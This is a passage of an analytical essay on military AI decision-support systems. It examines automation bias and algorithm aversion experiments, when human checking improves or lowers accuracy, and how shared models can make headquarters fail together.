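| Officer: 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Software: 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Past average: 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A single night can't show whether the officer forecasts better than the past average, because the officer scores better if the shelling happens and the average scores better if it does not. Over 100 nights with 10 shellings, someone who always answered 10% would get a seemingly excellent score of 0.09 without any skill, so officers and software both have to beat that score. Evaluators would also have to look separately at cases in which the commander acted on a forecast, since moving the troops away from the bridge might be the reason nobody shelled it.

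If the software's forecast is closer to the outcome than a competing forecast in 60% of cases, an army needs about 200 cases for an 80% chance of distinguishing this from luck. A large supply organisation could collect that many in days, but a headquarters that forecasts shelling every night would need about seven months. No army will have 200 nuclear crises to learn from, so commanders will have to judge an algorithm's advice in a nuclear crisis without a record of how often it has been right.

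## Do people follow, reject or correct the machine?

Few algorithms will have a long enough record in war for commanders to trust them unchecked, so armies rely on officers to catch errors. Supporters of the third position assume officers can do this, while many critics expect them to approve whatever the algorithm recommends. In experiments, military participants have mostly kept to their own judgement or preferred a human adviser. Accidents and press reports from wars suggest people under pressure may behave differently.

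### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the U.S. Military Academy, West Point. The cadets judged from pictures whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of the wing and the shape of the wingtip and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds and some features partly or wholly hidden.

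In most rounds a cadet gave an answer, received advice and could then change the answer. The adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They chose at random whether the advice was right. They had run the same experiment in nine countries in 2022. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from that experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

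Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which a careful participant could always see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

These percentages understate how often bad advice misled people, because they include the trials in which the algorithm was right, about half of the total. If only the other half of the 516 trials is counted, the rate is 20 out of 258, or about 8%. Kahn and colleagues also counted only trials with wrong advice, but adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

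Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected right advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. This probably overstates the aversion, because the 44.4% seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer, received matching advice and had no reason to switch. They say the analysis covers trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would have received advice in about 519 trials in total, almost exactly the 516 they counted.

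If the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, about 59 would have been wrong in the 258 or so trials with right advice. Cadets switched in about 29 of the 258, so by this rough estimate they accepted the correction about half the time. They would then have rejected a correction they needed in about 30 trials, far fewer than the 229 rejections in the published count.

It is hard to know how much of the cadets' advantage came from their training. The public took part three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools, although Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the task needs no technical knowledge. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, scoring 77% in practice. The public scored 52%, about what guessing would give, and people who are guessing have good reason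 to follow an adviser. The gap remains after adjusting for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. In that analysis, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that education about AI protected the cadets.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so an exaggerated test report would probably mislead the same cadets.

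The cadets also gave an answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Maven analyst sees the yellow box first. People tend to defend a first impression, as Kahneman noticed among the Israeli army's interviewers, so this order may have made the cadets less likely to accept advice, whether right or wrong. The experiment could not test whether they would overlook something the system had failed to flag, because they could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

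### A little knowledge of AI

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. In China and Russia they surveyed only city dwellers. They scored each person's background in AI by combining factual knowledge, familiarity and experience.

People with the least background were slightly averse to algorithms. Those with a little were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

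If a little knowledge of AI causes overconfidence, giving every officer a one-hour introduction could increase it. The survey cannot establish causation, because Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew and did not teach them anything. It also included few well-informed people. Kahn and colleagues report that only 25 of the 9,000 answered the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 33 of the 236 cadets.

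Horowitz and Kahn studied the general public partly because they saw no reason to expect the fairly junior personnel who identify aircraft to perform the task differently from anyone else. The West Point results suggest that future officers do differ. The nine-country figures therefore may not reliably predict how often an army's own staff will follow bad advice.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

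*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, was the largest of the military experiments and used a more realistic task. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross wanted to learn whether military personnel would defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. They rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

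Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The difference was greatest when a strike was likely to cause heavy civilian harm. It disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information.

The researchers call this strong evidence of algorithm aversion, and it certainly counts against the claim that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. But a low approval rate shows aversion in the strict sense only if the recommendations were right. If some were wrong, the participants who refused them were doing their job. The law is also meant to encourage some hesitation when a strike may kill many civilians.

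Comparing software with human officers also doesn't show whether participants trusted both too much. If they approved 80% of an officer's wrong recommendations and 70% of the software's, they would look averse to the algorithm while still approving most of its mistakes.

The extra detail may have helped participants see that a recommendation was sound, in which case explanations would help them approve good strikes and refuse bad ones. Or it may have made every recommendation more persuasive. The researchers favour the first interpretation, reporting that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. A direct test would be to attach equally detailed explanations to wrong recommendations and see whether approvals fell. Shereshevsky himself describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

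Press accounts of the war in Gaza describe Israeli officers approving a machine's recommendations with little checking. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) recounts a 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, in which six Israeli intelligence officers described the use of Lavender, a system that proposes targets. One spoke of spending about 20 seconds on a proposed target and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The Israeli military disputed the investigation's account of Lavender, and Kahn and colleagues doubt that checks lasted only seconds.

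Both accounts could be accurate, though one rests on six officers, who are not a representative sample, and the other on 2,015 people answering questions outside combat. The same captain might hesitate over a single hypothetical strike in a survey but, three weeks into a campaign, approve dozens of real ones because her commander had already decided how much error to accept.

### Labels in the gunsight

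In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment, funded by the Australian Army, in which 81 trainee officers watched short films and aimed a simulated remote weapon with a mouse. In each film, a stranger approached friendly soldiers and produced a firearm, a camera or a phone. The trainees were supposed to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some films carried labels like those that computer vision adds to a video, and the researchers made some of these labels wrong.

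In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) found that the labels made no statistically significant difference, whether they were right or wrong. After the first 54 participants, they suspected the films were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred and darkened the picture for another 27. The labels still had no significant effect.

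The trainees seem to have trusted their own eyes, which were not always reliable. In one set of films, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision when a person in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% when the same person carried a camera. In the blurred films, the figure for the camera was 20%. Most participants would therefore have shot somebody holding a camera, which the researchers blame on the camera's unusual shape. A correct label should have helped here. But the model was built on the assumption that a label has the same effect whatever the person is carrying, so it could have missed a benefit that appeared only with the camera.

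The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. For the person with the rifle in the blurred films, the model's estimates are 90% with a correct label, 87% with an incorrect one and 70% with none. With 27 participants, even a gap of 20 percentage points could be due to chance. An incorrect label oddly appears to help, which is another reason not to read much into these figures.

The researchers had told all the participants beforehand that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest that some decided to ignore the labels altogether. Because everyone received this warning, there is no way to tell how much it mattered. Only 10 of the 81 participants had ever operated a remote weapon, and only four had been in combat.

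### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F/A-18 within two weeks of each other, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment that tells friend from enemy went wrong, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

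The British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado found that the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

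The crews therefore acted largely as they had been trained to. The term "automation bias" describes the result, but using it places the fault in the operator's mind when much of it lay in the doctrine. A questionnaire about the crews' attitudes to technology might not have revealed the problem.

The USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 is a less straightforward example of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest. The U.S. Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the aircraft climbing on a normal commercial route and transmitting a civilian code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a military code. The captain fired, and all 290 people aboard the airliner died.

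Aegis had the right data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the captain had no such finding to overrule. Fogarty thought that stress might have played a major part in the incident, along with the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. He also recommended looking at ways to show altitude on the ship's large shared displays. A clearer display might have helped the crew more than greater trust in the system.

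In the Minab case, some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, so they may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was current. That would be the kind of automation bias the West Point experiment could not measure. No published account describes an officer who doubted that the building was a barracks and then deferred to the software.

### What a short experiment can miss

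The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, whereas an officer may use the same software every day for a year. If it is nearly always right, she has less and less reason to look closely. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the West Point experiment, about half the advice was wrong, which gave cadets reason to stay alert. With software that is 97% accurate, an officer would see about one error in every 33 recommendations.

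Fatigue is another difference. The Australian trainees judged 12 films in about 20 minutes, and the study did not test how they would judge many more at the end of a night shift.

The cadets also answered alone, without a commander waiting for the target list. Kahn and colleagues accept that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to senior leaders' decisions rather than to an operator's bias, and they suggest studying such errors in laboratory experiments with teams. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, since training operators would do little to prevent errors caused by their orders.

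Dobos and colleagues describe another pressure to follow the machine, called moral buffering. A person who follows a machine's advice can share the blame with the machine, or with whoever authorised its use, and so feel less guilt if the decision turns out badly. Simulations may not capture this pressure, because no one taking part has to live with having killed real people.

The experiments leave out wartime conditions that could make officers either more or less likely to follow a recommendation. Refusing a strike in a survey has no consequences, whereas an officer in war may believe that a launcher she spares will kill soldiers she knows. But stress can also lead people to reject or misread correct data, as it apparently did aboard the Vincennes. The experiments show that people do not always defer to the machine, but they give little idea of how often officers catch errors on duty.

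### When checking makes a good system worse

Even an officer who catches many errors can lower a system's accuracy by rejecting good recommendations as well. Suppose the system is right in a share *p* of cases. The officer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right recommendations. Then:

accuracy after checking = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

The first term covers the right recommendations that the officer accepts, and the second covers the wrong ones she corrects. The formula fits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves the right one. It overstates the officer's performance when there are many options, since she can reject a bad plan and choose another bad one.

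The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if an officer catches half the errors (*c* = 0.5) and overrides 5% of the correct recommendations (*f* = 0.05).

| Accuracy before checking | Errors caught | Right recommendations overridden | Accuracy after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 86% |
| 90% | 500 | 450 | 90.5% |
| 97% | 150 | 485 | 93.65% |
| 99% | 50 | 495 | 94.55% |

The officer is equally good in every row, but as the system improves, she has fewer wrong recommendations to catch and more right ones to reject by mistake. Checking raises accuracy only if *c*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*). With a system that is 90% accurate, she has to be more than 9 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 97%, she has to be more than 32 times as likely.

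Accuracy gives equal weight to an uncaught error and a wrong rejection, which are seldom equally harmful. When the machine is right 97% of the time, the officer overrides 485 right recommendations for every 150 errors she catches, or about 3.2 to 1. Her check is still worthwhile if an uncaught error does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. A strike on a fixed building easily meets this condition, but defending a ship against missiles may not, because a wrong rejection could kill the crew.

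Nobody has published values of *c* and *f* for officers in combat. They can't be read directly from the West Point figures, since the 44% that Kahn and colleagues call aversion is not *f*. The rough reconstruction above, which counts a final answer as the outcome of the check, gives *c* of about 0.69 and *f* of about 0.12 for the cadets. At those values, checking would help a system that was less than about 85% accurate and hurt a more accurate one. This may overstate how well the cadets checked, because it assumes they were as accurate under time pressure as in practice.

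Research outside the military supports the same conclusion. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to do best when the person was better than the AI, but adding a person to a better AI tended to reduce performance. The losses were mostly in tasks that required a decision. Few of these experiments resembled a headquarters, but they give armies good reason not to assume that a person and a machine together are safer than either alone.

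### Training and design

The evidence for explaining recommendations is mixed. In the Israeli experiments, giving participants more information about a recommendation removed their preference for human analysts. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no clear difference to how well people and AI performed together. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

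Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs get users to question an output and verify it independently. On that view, an officer gains more from the original satellite image and its date than from a paragraph on why the software labelled a building a barracks, because she can check the label against the image but not against the paragraph.

The West Point results give training less support than they might seem to. Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but they were not randomly assigned to West Point, and Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training was responsible. On the published figures, cadets were also no better than the public at accepting right advice. An army could learn more by randomly choosing half of its new analysts to practise on cases with hidden errors, then testing all of them a few months later. The test should include right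 recommendations too, because a course that only made analysts more suspicious would raise both *c* and *f*.

Software can easily require users to record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. All the cadets did this, so the experiment cannot show whether it helps. Nor can the Australian study show whether it helps to warn users that a system makes mistakes, because every participant received the warning.

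Under the same formula, checking could work better if an officer's doubt triggered a second look instead of an immediate rejection. Suppose officers using a 97% accurate system had to obtain a new observation before overriding it, and this cut wrong rejections from 5% to 1% of correct recommendations. If they still caught half the system's errors, checking would raise accuracy to about 97.5% instead of lowering it to 93.65%. Checking would improve accuracy as long as they caught more than about a third of the errors. This design suits a fixed building better than an incoming missile, which leaves less time for a second look. For a strike, the software should also hold the attack while the officer looks, because otherwise the need for new evidence would make it harder to refuse.

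An army can measure *c* by planting known errors among the recommendations in an exercise, without telling the reviewers which they are. About 100 planted errors would give the share caught to within roughly 10 percentage points. The army could also calculate *f* from the correct recommendations that reviewers rejected in the same exercise. The exercise should last several full shifts and come after weeks of normal use, when reviewers have had time to get used to a system that is usually right.

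## Does standardised judgement make forces fail together?

If every headquarters uses the same software, one wrong recommendation may lead them all to make the same wrong decision on the same day. Critics of standardised judgement also claim that an enemy can predict a standardised force, that its officers consider fewer kinds of option, and that they lose the skill to decide without the system. A force could have one of these problems without the others, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

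### Five headquarters and one model

Errors are correlated when decision-makers err together because they share data, a model or a method. Suppose five headquarters each make a wrong decision 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that none errs is 0.9^5, or 59%, so at least one errs in 41% of cases. The chance that all five err is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If all five follow one model that is wrong 10% of the time, they are right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one errs and the chance that all five err are both 10%.

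| The force fails if | Independent headquarters | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| at least one errs | 41% | 10% |
| three or more err | 0.9% | 10% |
| all five err | 0.001% | 10% |

The expected number of errors is the same in both columns (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Sharing a model changes only whether the errors happen together.

The shared model is safer when a single mistake can lose the battle. If five divisions hold one defensive line and the enemy can win by breaking through anywhere, the shared model's 10% risk is much better than the 41% risk from independent judgement. Independent judgement is safer when only one headquarters needs to be right, as when five watch for the same missile raid and any of them can raise the alarm. Many campaigns fall between these cases. If an army can survive two lost battles but not three, a shared model would need an error rate below 0.9% to be as safe as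 five independent headquarters that are each wrong 10% of the time.

Real headquarters are never fully independent, with or without the software. Suppose a faulty shared database misleads all five in 5% of cases, and each headquarters also makes separate mistakes that bring its total error rate to 10%. All five then err together at least 5% of the time, which is at least 5,000 times as often as if their errors were independent. The wrong label on the school in Minab could have misled any number of careful officers in this way.

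### Averaging, and how alike the models are

Independent judgements become more valuable when somebody combines them. In the earlier river-crossing example, where the algorithm had a mean squared error of 16, the average of nine independent officers (bias 2, noise 6) would score:

2² + 6²/9 = 4 + 4 = 8

That is half the algorithm's error. Averaging nine copies of the algorithm still gives 16, because a shared bias does not average out.

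The officers lose this advantage if they influence one another. If *r* is the correlation between any two officers' deviations, the squared noise of the average of *n* officers is:

noise² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

With nine officers and a correlation of 0.5, the squared noise is 20 and the total error is 24, which is higher than the algorithm's. The two methods have equal total error at a correlation of 0.25. Five headquarters don't benefit from averaging if each plans its own crossing and nobody combines their estimates.

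Using several language models may not fully restore independence, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. An army that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get less variety than one that buys two less accurate ones.

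Random choice is a lenient comparison, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would also tend to pick them. But an army needs to worry about agreement on a tempting wrong answer, whatever causes it.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had three models from different companies forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 he gives as typical for human forecasters. His measure probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because it subtracts the outcome (1 or 0) from the forecast. Any two uncertain forecasters will tend to be too low when an event happens and too high when it does not. If half the events happened, two people who each guessed at random between 30% and 70% would have errors correlated at about 0.95, without sharing any reasoning.

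Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. He took 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than he would expect if people were simply learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the size he estimated. The crowd was also considerably more accurate than any of the models, and a tired staff officer with no forecasting record might be easier to influence than this crowd.

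### When a better algorithm leaves the group worse off

The five headquarters above had the same error rate with or without the shared model. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a group can do worse with a shared algorithm, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any member of the group and nothing unusual happens.

In one hiring model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same list. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to hire the next person on the same list, which may already have led the first firm to a poor choice.

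In a military example with invented numbers, a launcher is hidden at one of three sites, and two headquarters can each send a drone to one site. They choose in random order and cannot pick the same site.

| | Launcher's site ranked first | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared software | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Each staff's own officers | 60% | 20% | 20% |

If both headquarters use the software, they search the top two sites on the same list and miss the launcher 15% of the time. If both rely on their own officers, the first misses it 40% of the time. The second then uses its own independent list to choose between the remaining two sites, and picks the right one 70% of the time. Both therefore miss in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of cases, even though each staff is less accurate than the software.

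A headquarters that wants to be the one to find the launcher will still choose the software. If the other headquarters uses the software, the first has a 42.5% chance of finding the launcher with the software and 40.5% without it. If the other relies on officers, the chances are 50.5% with the software and 44% without it. Both headquarters therefore adopt the software, and together they find the launcher less often.

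Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof needs two conditions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on that list. The firm that chooses second must also do better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would adopt even though it would leave them jointly worse off.

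The loss from sharing an algorithm can be small. In one of the paper's examples, the hired candidates were worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms, each firm's average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551. Sharing made no difference under one standard model of ranking errors, and under another, with 15 candidates, a firm did better by using the same ranking as its competitor. An accurate enough algorithm also removes the problem. If the software in the launcher example ranked the right site last only 10% of the time, the two headquarters would do better by sharing it.

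*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on how bad the result can be in a broader version of the model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its source selfishly, the group still gets at least half of the best possible total. That is a weak guarantee for an army, and it requires each source to be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The loss is unbounded if sources can violate this condition without limit. No one in the hiring model deliberately corrupts the rankings, but an enemy who builds convincing decoys is trying to make software rank a decoy above a real launcher.

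The hiring result applies only partly to military command. It holds when several headquarters choose from the same limited set of options, such as sites to search or routes through a mountain range, but not when five divisions each judge a different river, because one division's choice does not reduce the options left to the others. The model also adds up the value of separate hires, whereas in war one failure may cancel several successes.

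The largest difference is that firms compete, while headquarters have a common superior. In the launcher example, a general could order one headquarters to use the software and the other to rely on its officers. Whichever went first, they would then miss the launcher only 9% of the time, less often than if both used the same method. The Pentagon's policy of rewarding every unit for using AI makes such an order less likely.

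### Whether the enemy can predict the choice

An enemy could exploit a standardised force without finding any error in its software. Suppose an attack across the northern crossing succeeds 90% of the time if the enemy is waiting elsewhere and 30% if he is waiting there. For the southern crossing, the figures are 70% and 10%. Software that compares the crossings will always recommend the northern one, because it has the higher success rate both when guarded and when unguarded. An enemy who has learned this waits in the north, and the attack succeeds only 30% of the time. A commander who chooses the crossing by tossing a coin succeeds 50% of the time, whichever crossing the enemy guards.

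Always attacking in the north is still better than tossing a coin if the enemy waits there less than two-thirds of the time. The danger therefore depends on how well the enemy can predict the attacker. They might capture a copy of the software, study past operations, or feed it false information to see how the force reacts.

No published experiment appears to have measured whether commanders are easier to predict when they use decision-support software. The analyst Peter Layton makes a broader argument in *Human-Machine Teaming's Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made*, a 2025 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. He thinks software will push armies towards wars of attrition, because it can count destroyed tanks but cannot calculate when an enemy commander will panic. An opponent could then expect frontal, methodical fighting. Layton suggests that Ukraine's growing use of the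 Delta system may partly explain the shift to positional warfare there in 2023, but he calls this "conceivable, but unprovable", and minefields and drones would also explain much of the shift.

People are predictable too. An officer may favour the flank attack that worked last time, and an enemy can read published doctrine. Software with a fixed procedure can avoid such habits by choosing at random between good options. If the system records the random draw, an inspector can still reproduce the decision. The unintended variation in a language model's answers is a poor substitute, because nobody has checked that all the plans it might produce are acceptable.

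### More options, or more kinds of option

Software in the DASH 2 experiment generated 30 times as many options as people did, but the published results don't group options by approach, so they don't show whether the software or the people considered a wider range. For example, 300 ways to destroy a bridge may be combinations of five aircraft, six weapons and ten times of day, while three officers might propose bombing the bridge, jamming the radios of the unit that needs it, and leaving it intact for their own advance. Many similar options can still be useful. The U.S. Department of War quotes Colonel Ohlund as saying that this volume of output lets commanders carry out several strikes at once.

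Experiments outside the armed forces show that people can produce more ideas but with less variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites one in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because the model had given different people similar suggestions. *AI and jobs* (2025) describes a reanalysis of an experiment in which people invented gifts and toys. Judges had rated the ideas produced with ChatGPT as more creative. But in the toy task, which had the most extreme result, only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unlike any of the others, compared with 100% of the ideas from people working without it.

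The effect seems to grow as more people use the same system. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that AI help improved each person's work and reduced their effort, but the group's work became less varied as more people adopted it. Using a more varied set of AI agents helped preserve the group's variety.

Asking a language model for bolder ideas may make them less varied. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), researchers gave a model 100 product ideas and told it to make each one bolder. The ideas became much more alike, and the model added a scent to many of the products. Variety improved substantially when people guided the model's exploration of the problem.

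Toys and gifts are very different from military courses of action. Almost anything can make a good toy, but terrain, fuel and law rule out most military plans, so a staff may have less variety to lose by using AI. The evidence from military participants is more relevant but much weaker.

At the U.S. Army War College in July 2025, a team in a Pacific war game asked a language model for a plan and got one that looked valid but ignored resource limits. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report in *AI Command and Staff* that the team became fixed on this plan and took half an hour to notice the flaw. Even then, one player said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. In another exercise that month, Army strategists used the same system to plan a response to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor the model's output raised the question of Taiwan.

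The first case is a plausible example of narrowing, but it involves only one team. In the second, the students had left out Taiwan themselves, so the case shows only that the model did not widen their view. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

*Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes four planning exercises in 2024–25 in which students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model. They used it most during mission analysis, when a staff tries to broaden its view of the problem. They also used it more outside their own specialities, while specialists often found that it repeated what they already knew. This suggests that officers turn to the model where they are least able to notice its omissions. The college relied on surveys and usage data and did not compare how varied the plans were.

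In an experiment at the Army's staff college, two students with AI agents prepared a mission analysis in parallel with a staff of 14 students. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) reports that the AI briefing was 60% equivalent to the human one, where 100% meant an exact match. This measure could penalise variety, because the AI briefing would have scored lower for including an important point that all 14 students had missed.

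*AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (Denzel, 2026) describes how Denzel's planning team at U.S. Forces Japan used language models to quickly produce several similar-looking accounts of the command's purpose. Each was coherent but failed in a different place, usually by treating one of the command's roles as less important than another. Officers had to find these failures. The planners concluded that no single account would work and recommended that the commander keep three separate roles.

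### Losing the skill to plan without the system

In the staff college experiment, 14 students worked for about five hours, while two students using AI worked for about two hours, which is roughly 70 person-hours compared with 4. If an army staffed its headquarters on that basis, most of the officers who now learn mission analysis by doing it would get no practice.

The instructor and student who ran the experiment reply that AI can sharpen officers' skills by freeing them from routine summarising for harder work, such as framing the problem and making ethical judgements. That could be true of officers who already know how to analyse a mission. But a captain may learn to frame a problem partly by reading 200 pages of orders and finding the contradictions herself. The experiment didn't test whether AI sharpens or weakens these skills, because nobody asked the two students to repeat the analysis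 later without it.

A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, and produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Three captains from its staff, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, report that the AI invented control measures (the named lines and points that coordinate units on a map) and got travel times wrong by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors, but they had presumably learned to plan before such tools existed, so the exercise does not show whether officers trained with AI from the start would catch them.

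Research outside the military gives some reason for concern. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, published in March 2026, describes a Wharton study in which people relied on an AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The study shows how people behave while they have the AI, but provides little evidence of what they can do after losing it. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity* cites a more relevant finding, that people's work remained more alike after researchers withdrew the AI, though more similar work is not necessarily worse.

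The prediction that command staffs will lose skill therefore remains reasonable but untested. An army could test it by randomly assigning half its staff groups to plan with AI for six months, then giving every group the same problem with the network switched off. If the prediction is right, skill loss would also make headquarters more likely to fail together, because an enemy who jammed the network would leave them all without the software at once.

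### Doctrine already standardises judgement

Armies trained officers to think alike long before they had this software. The U.S. Army teaches one planning process, one set of map symbols and one format for orders, so its officers were never as independent as the five headquarters in the first column of the table. The soldiers' rule of thumb at checkpoints in Afghanistan led different units to make the same mistake about harmless drivers. Shared procedures also have benefits. When the radios fail, a battalion commander can guess what the neighbouring battalion will do because both learned the same drills.

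Doctrine already makes officers less than perfectly independent, but it mostly standardises the questions and leaves the answers to the commander. John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, points out that his country's doctrine describes itself as "authoritative but requires judgement in application". In *From aye, aye to AI*, he shares Ringquist and Thompson's worry that officers who accept a model's finished answers will stop exercising their judgement. Two colonels who follow the same planning process can still choose different crossings, but they will choose the same one if both accept the top option from the same software and data.

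Harvey adds that an officer can trace a doctrinal rule to its authors and reasons, but cannot do the same for a model's recommendation. His comparison is somewhat too favourable to doctrine, which he admits can lag behind reality. An army that trains everyone in an outdated method will also fail in many places at once. Software may go wrong faster, since one update can change the recommendations in every headquarters overnight, but engineers can reverse the update just as quickly.

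### Keeping judgements different

The easiest way to protect against a shared first impression is for officers to write down their own judgement before they see the software's. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking about a problem before giving it to the model, and the brigade at Fort Polk developed its courses of action by hand. Chapa and Cantu propose that planners compare their own analysis with the model's at fixed points. The staff can also average the written estimates. But written estimates don't protect against a false entry in a database that both the officers and the software use.

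Headquarters can also wait before exchanging plans. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) cites research in which groups solved problems better when their subgroups had only partial contact, because the subgroups did not all settle on one solution too early. For example, two planning cells could work separately for two hours and then compare results.

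A second model is less useful as a check when both models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models answer questions with one right and three wrong answers, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time, and they would give the same wrong answer in about 0.3% of cases. If instead both were wrong 6% of the time, and their wrong answers matched in 60% of those cases, as in Kim and colleagues' data, they would give the staff the same wrong answer in 3.6% of all cases. The second model would still expose nearly two-thirds of the first one's errors, but officers would have to resolve each disagreement.

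Armies can deliberately choose models that differ from one another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites work showing that equally accurate models can give conflicting predictions about the same case. Evaluators could run candidate models on past cases and choose two that seldom fail on the same ones, even if a third is slightly more accurate on average. The models should also draw on different data where possible.

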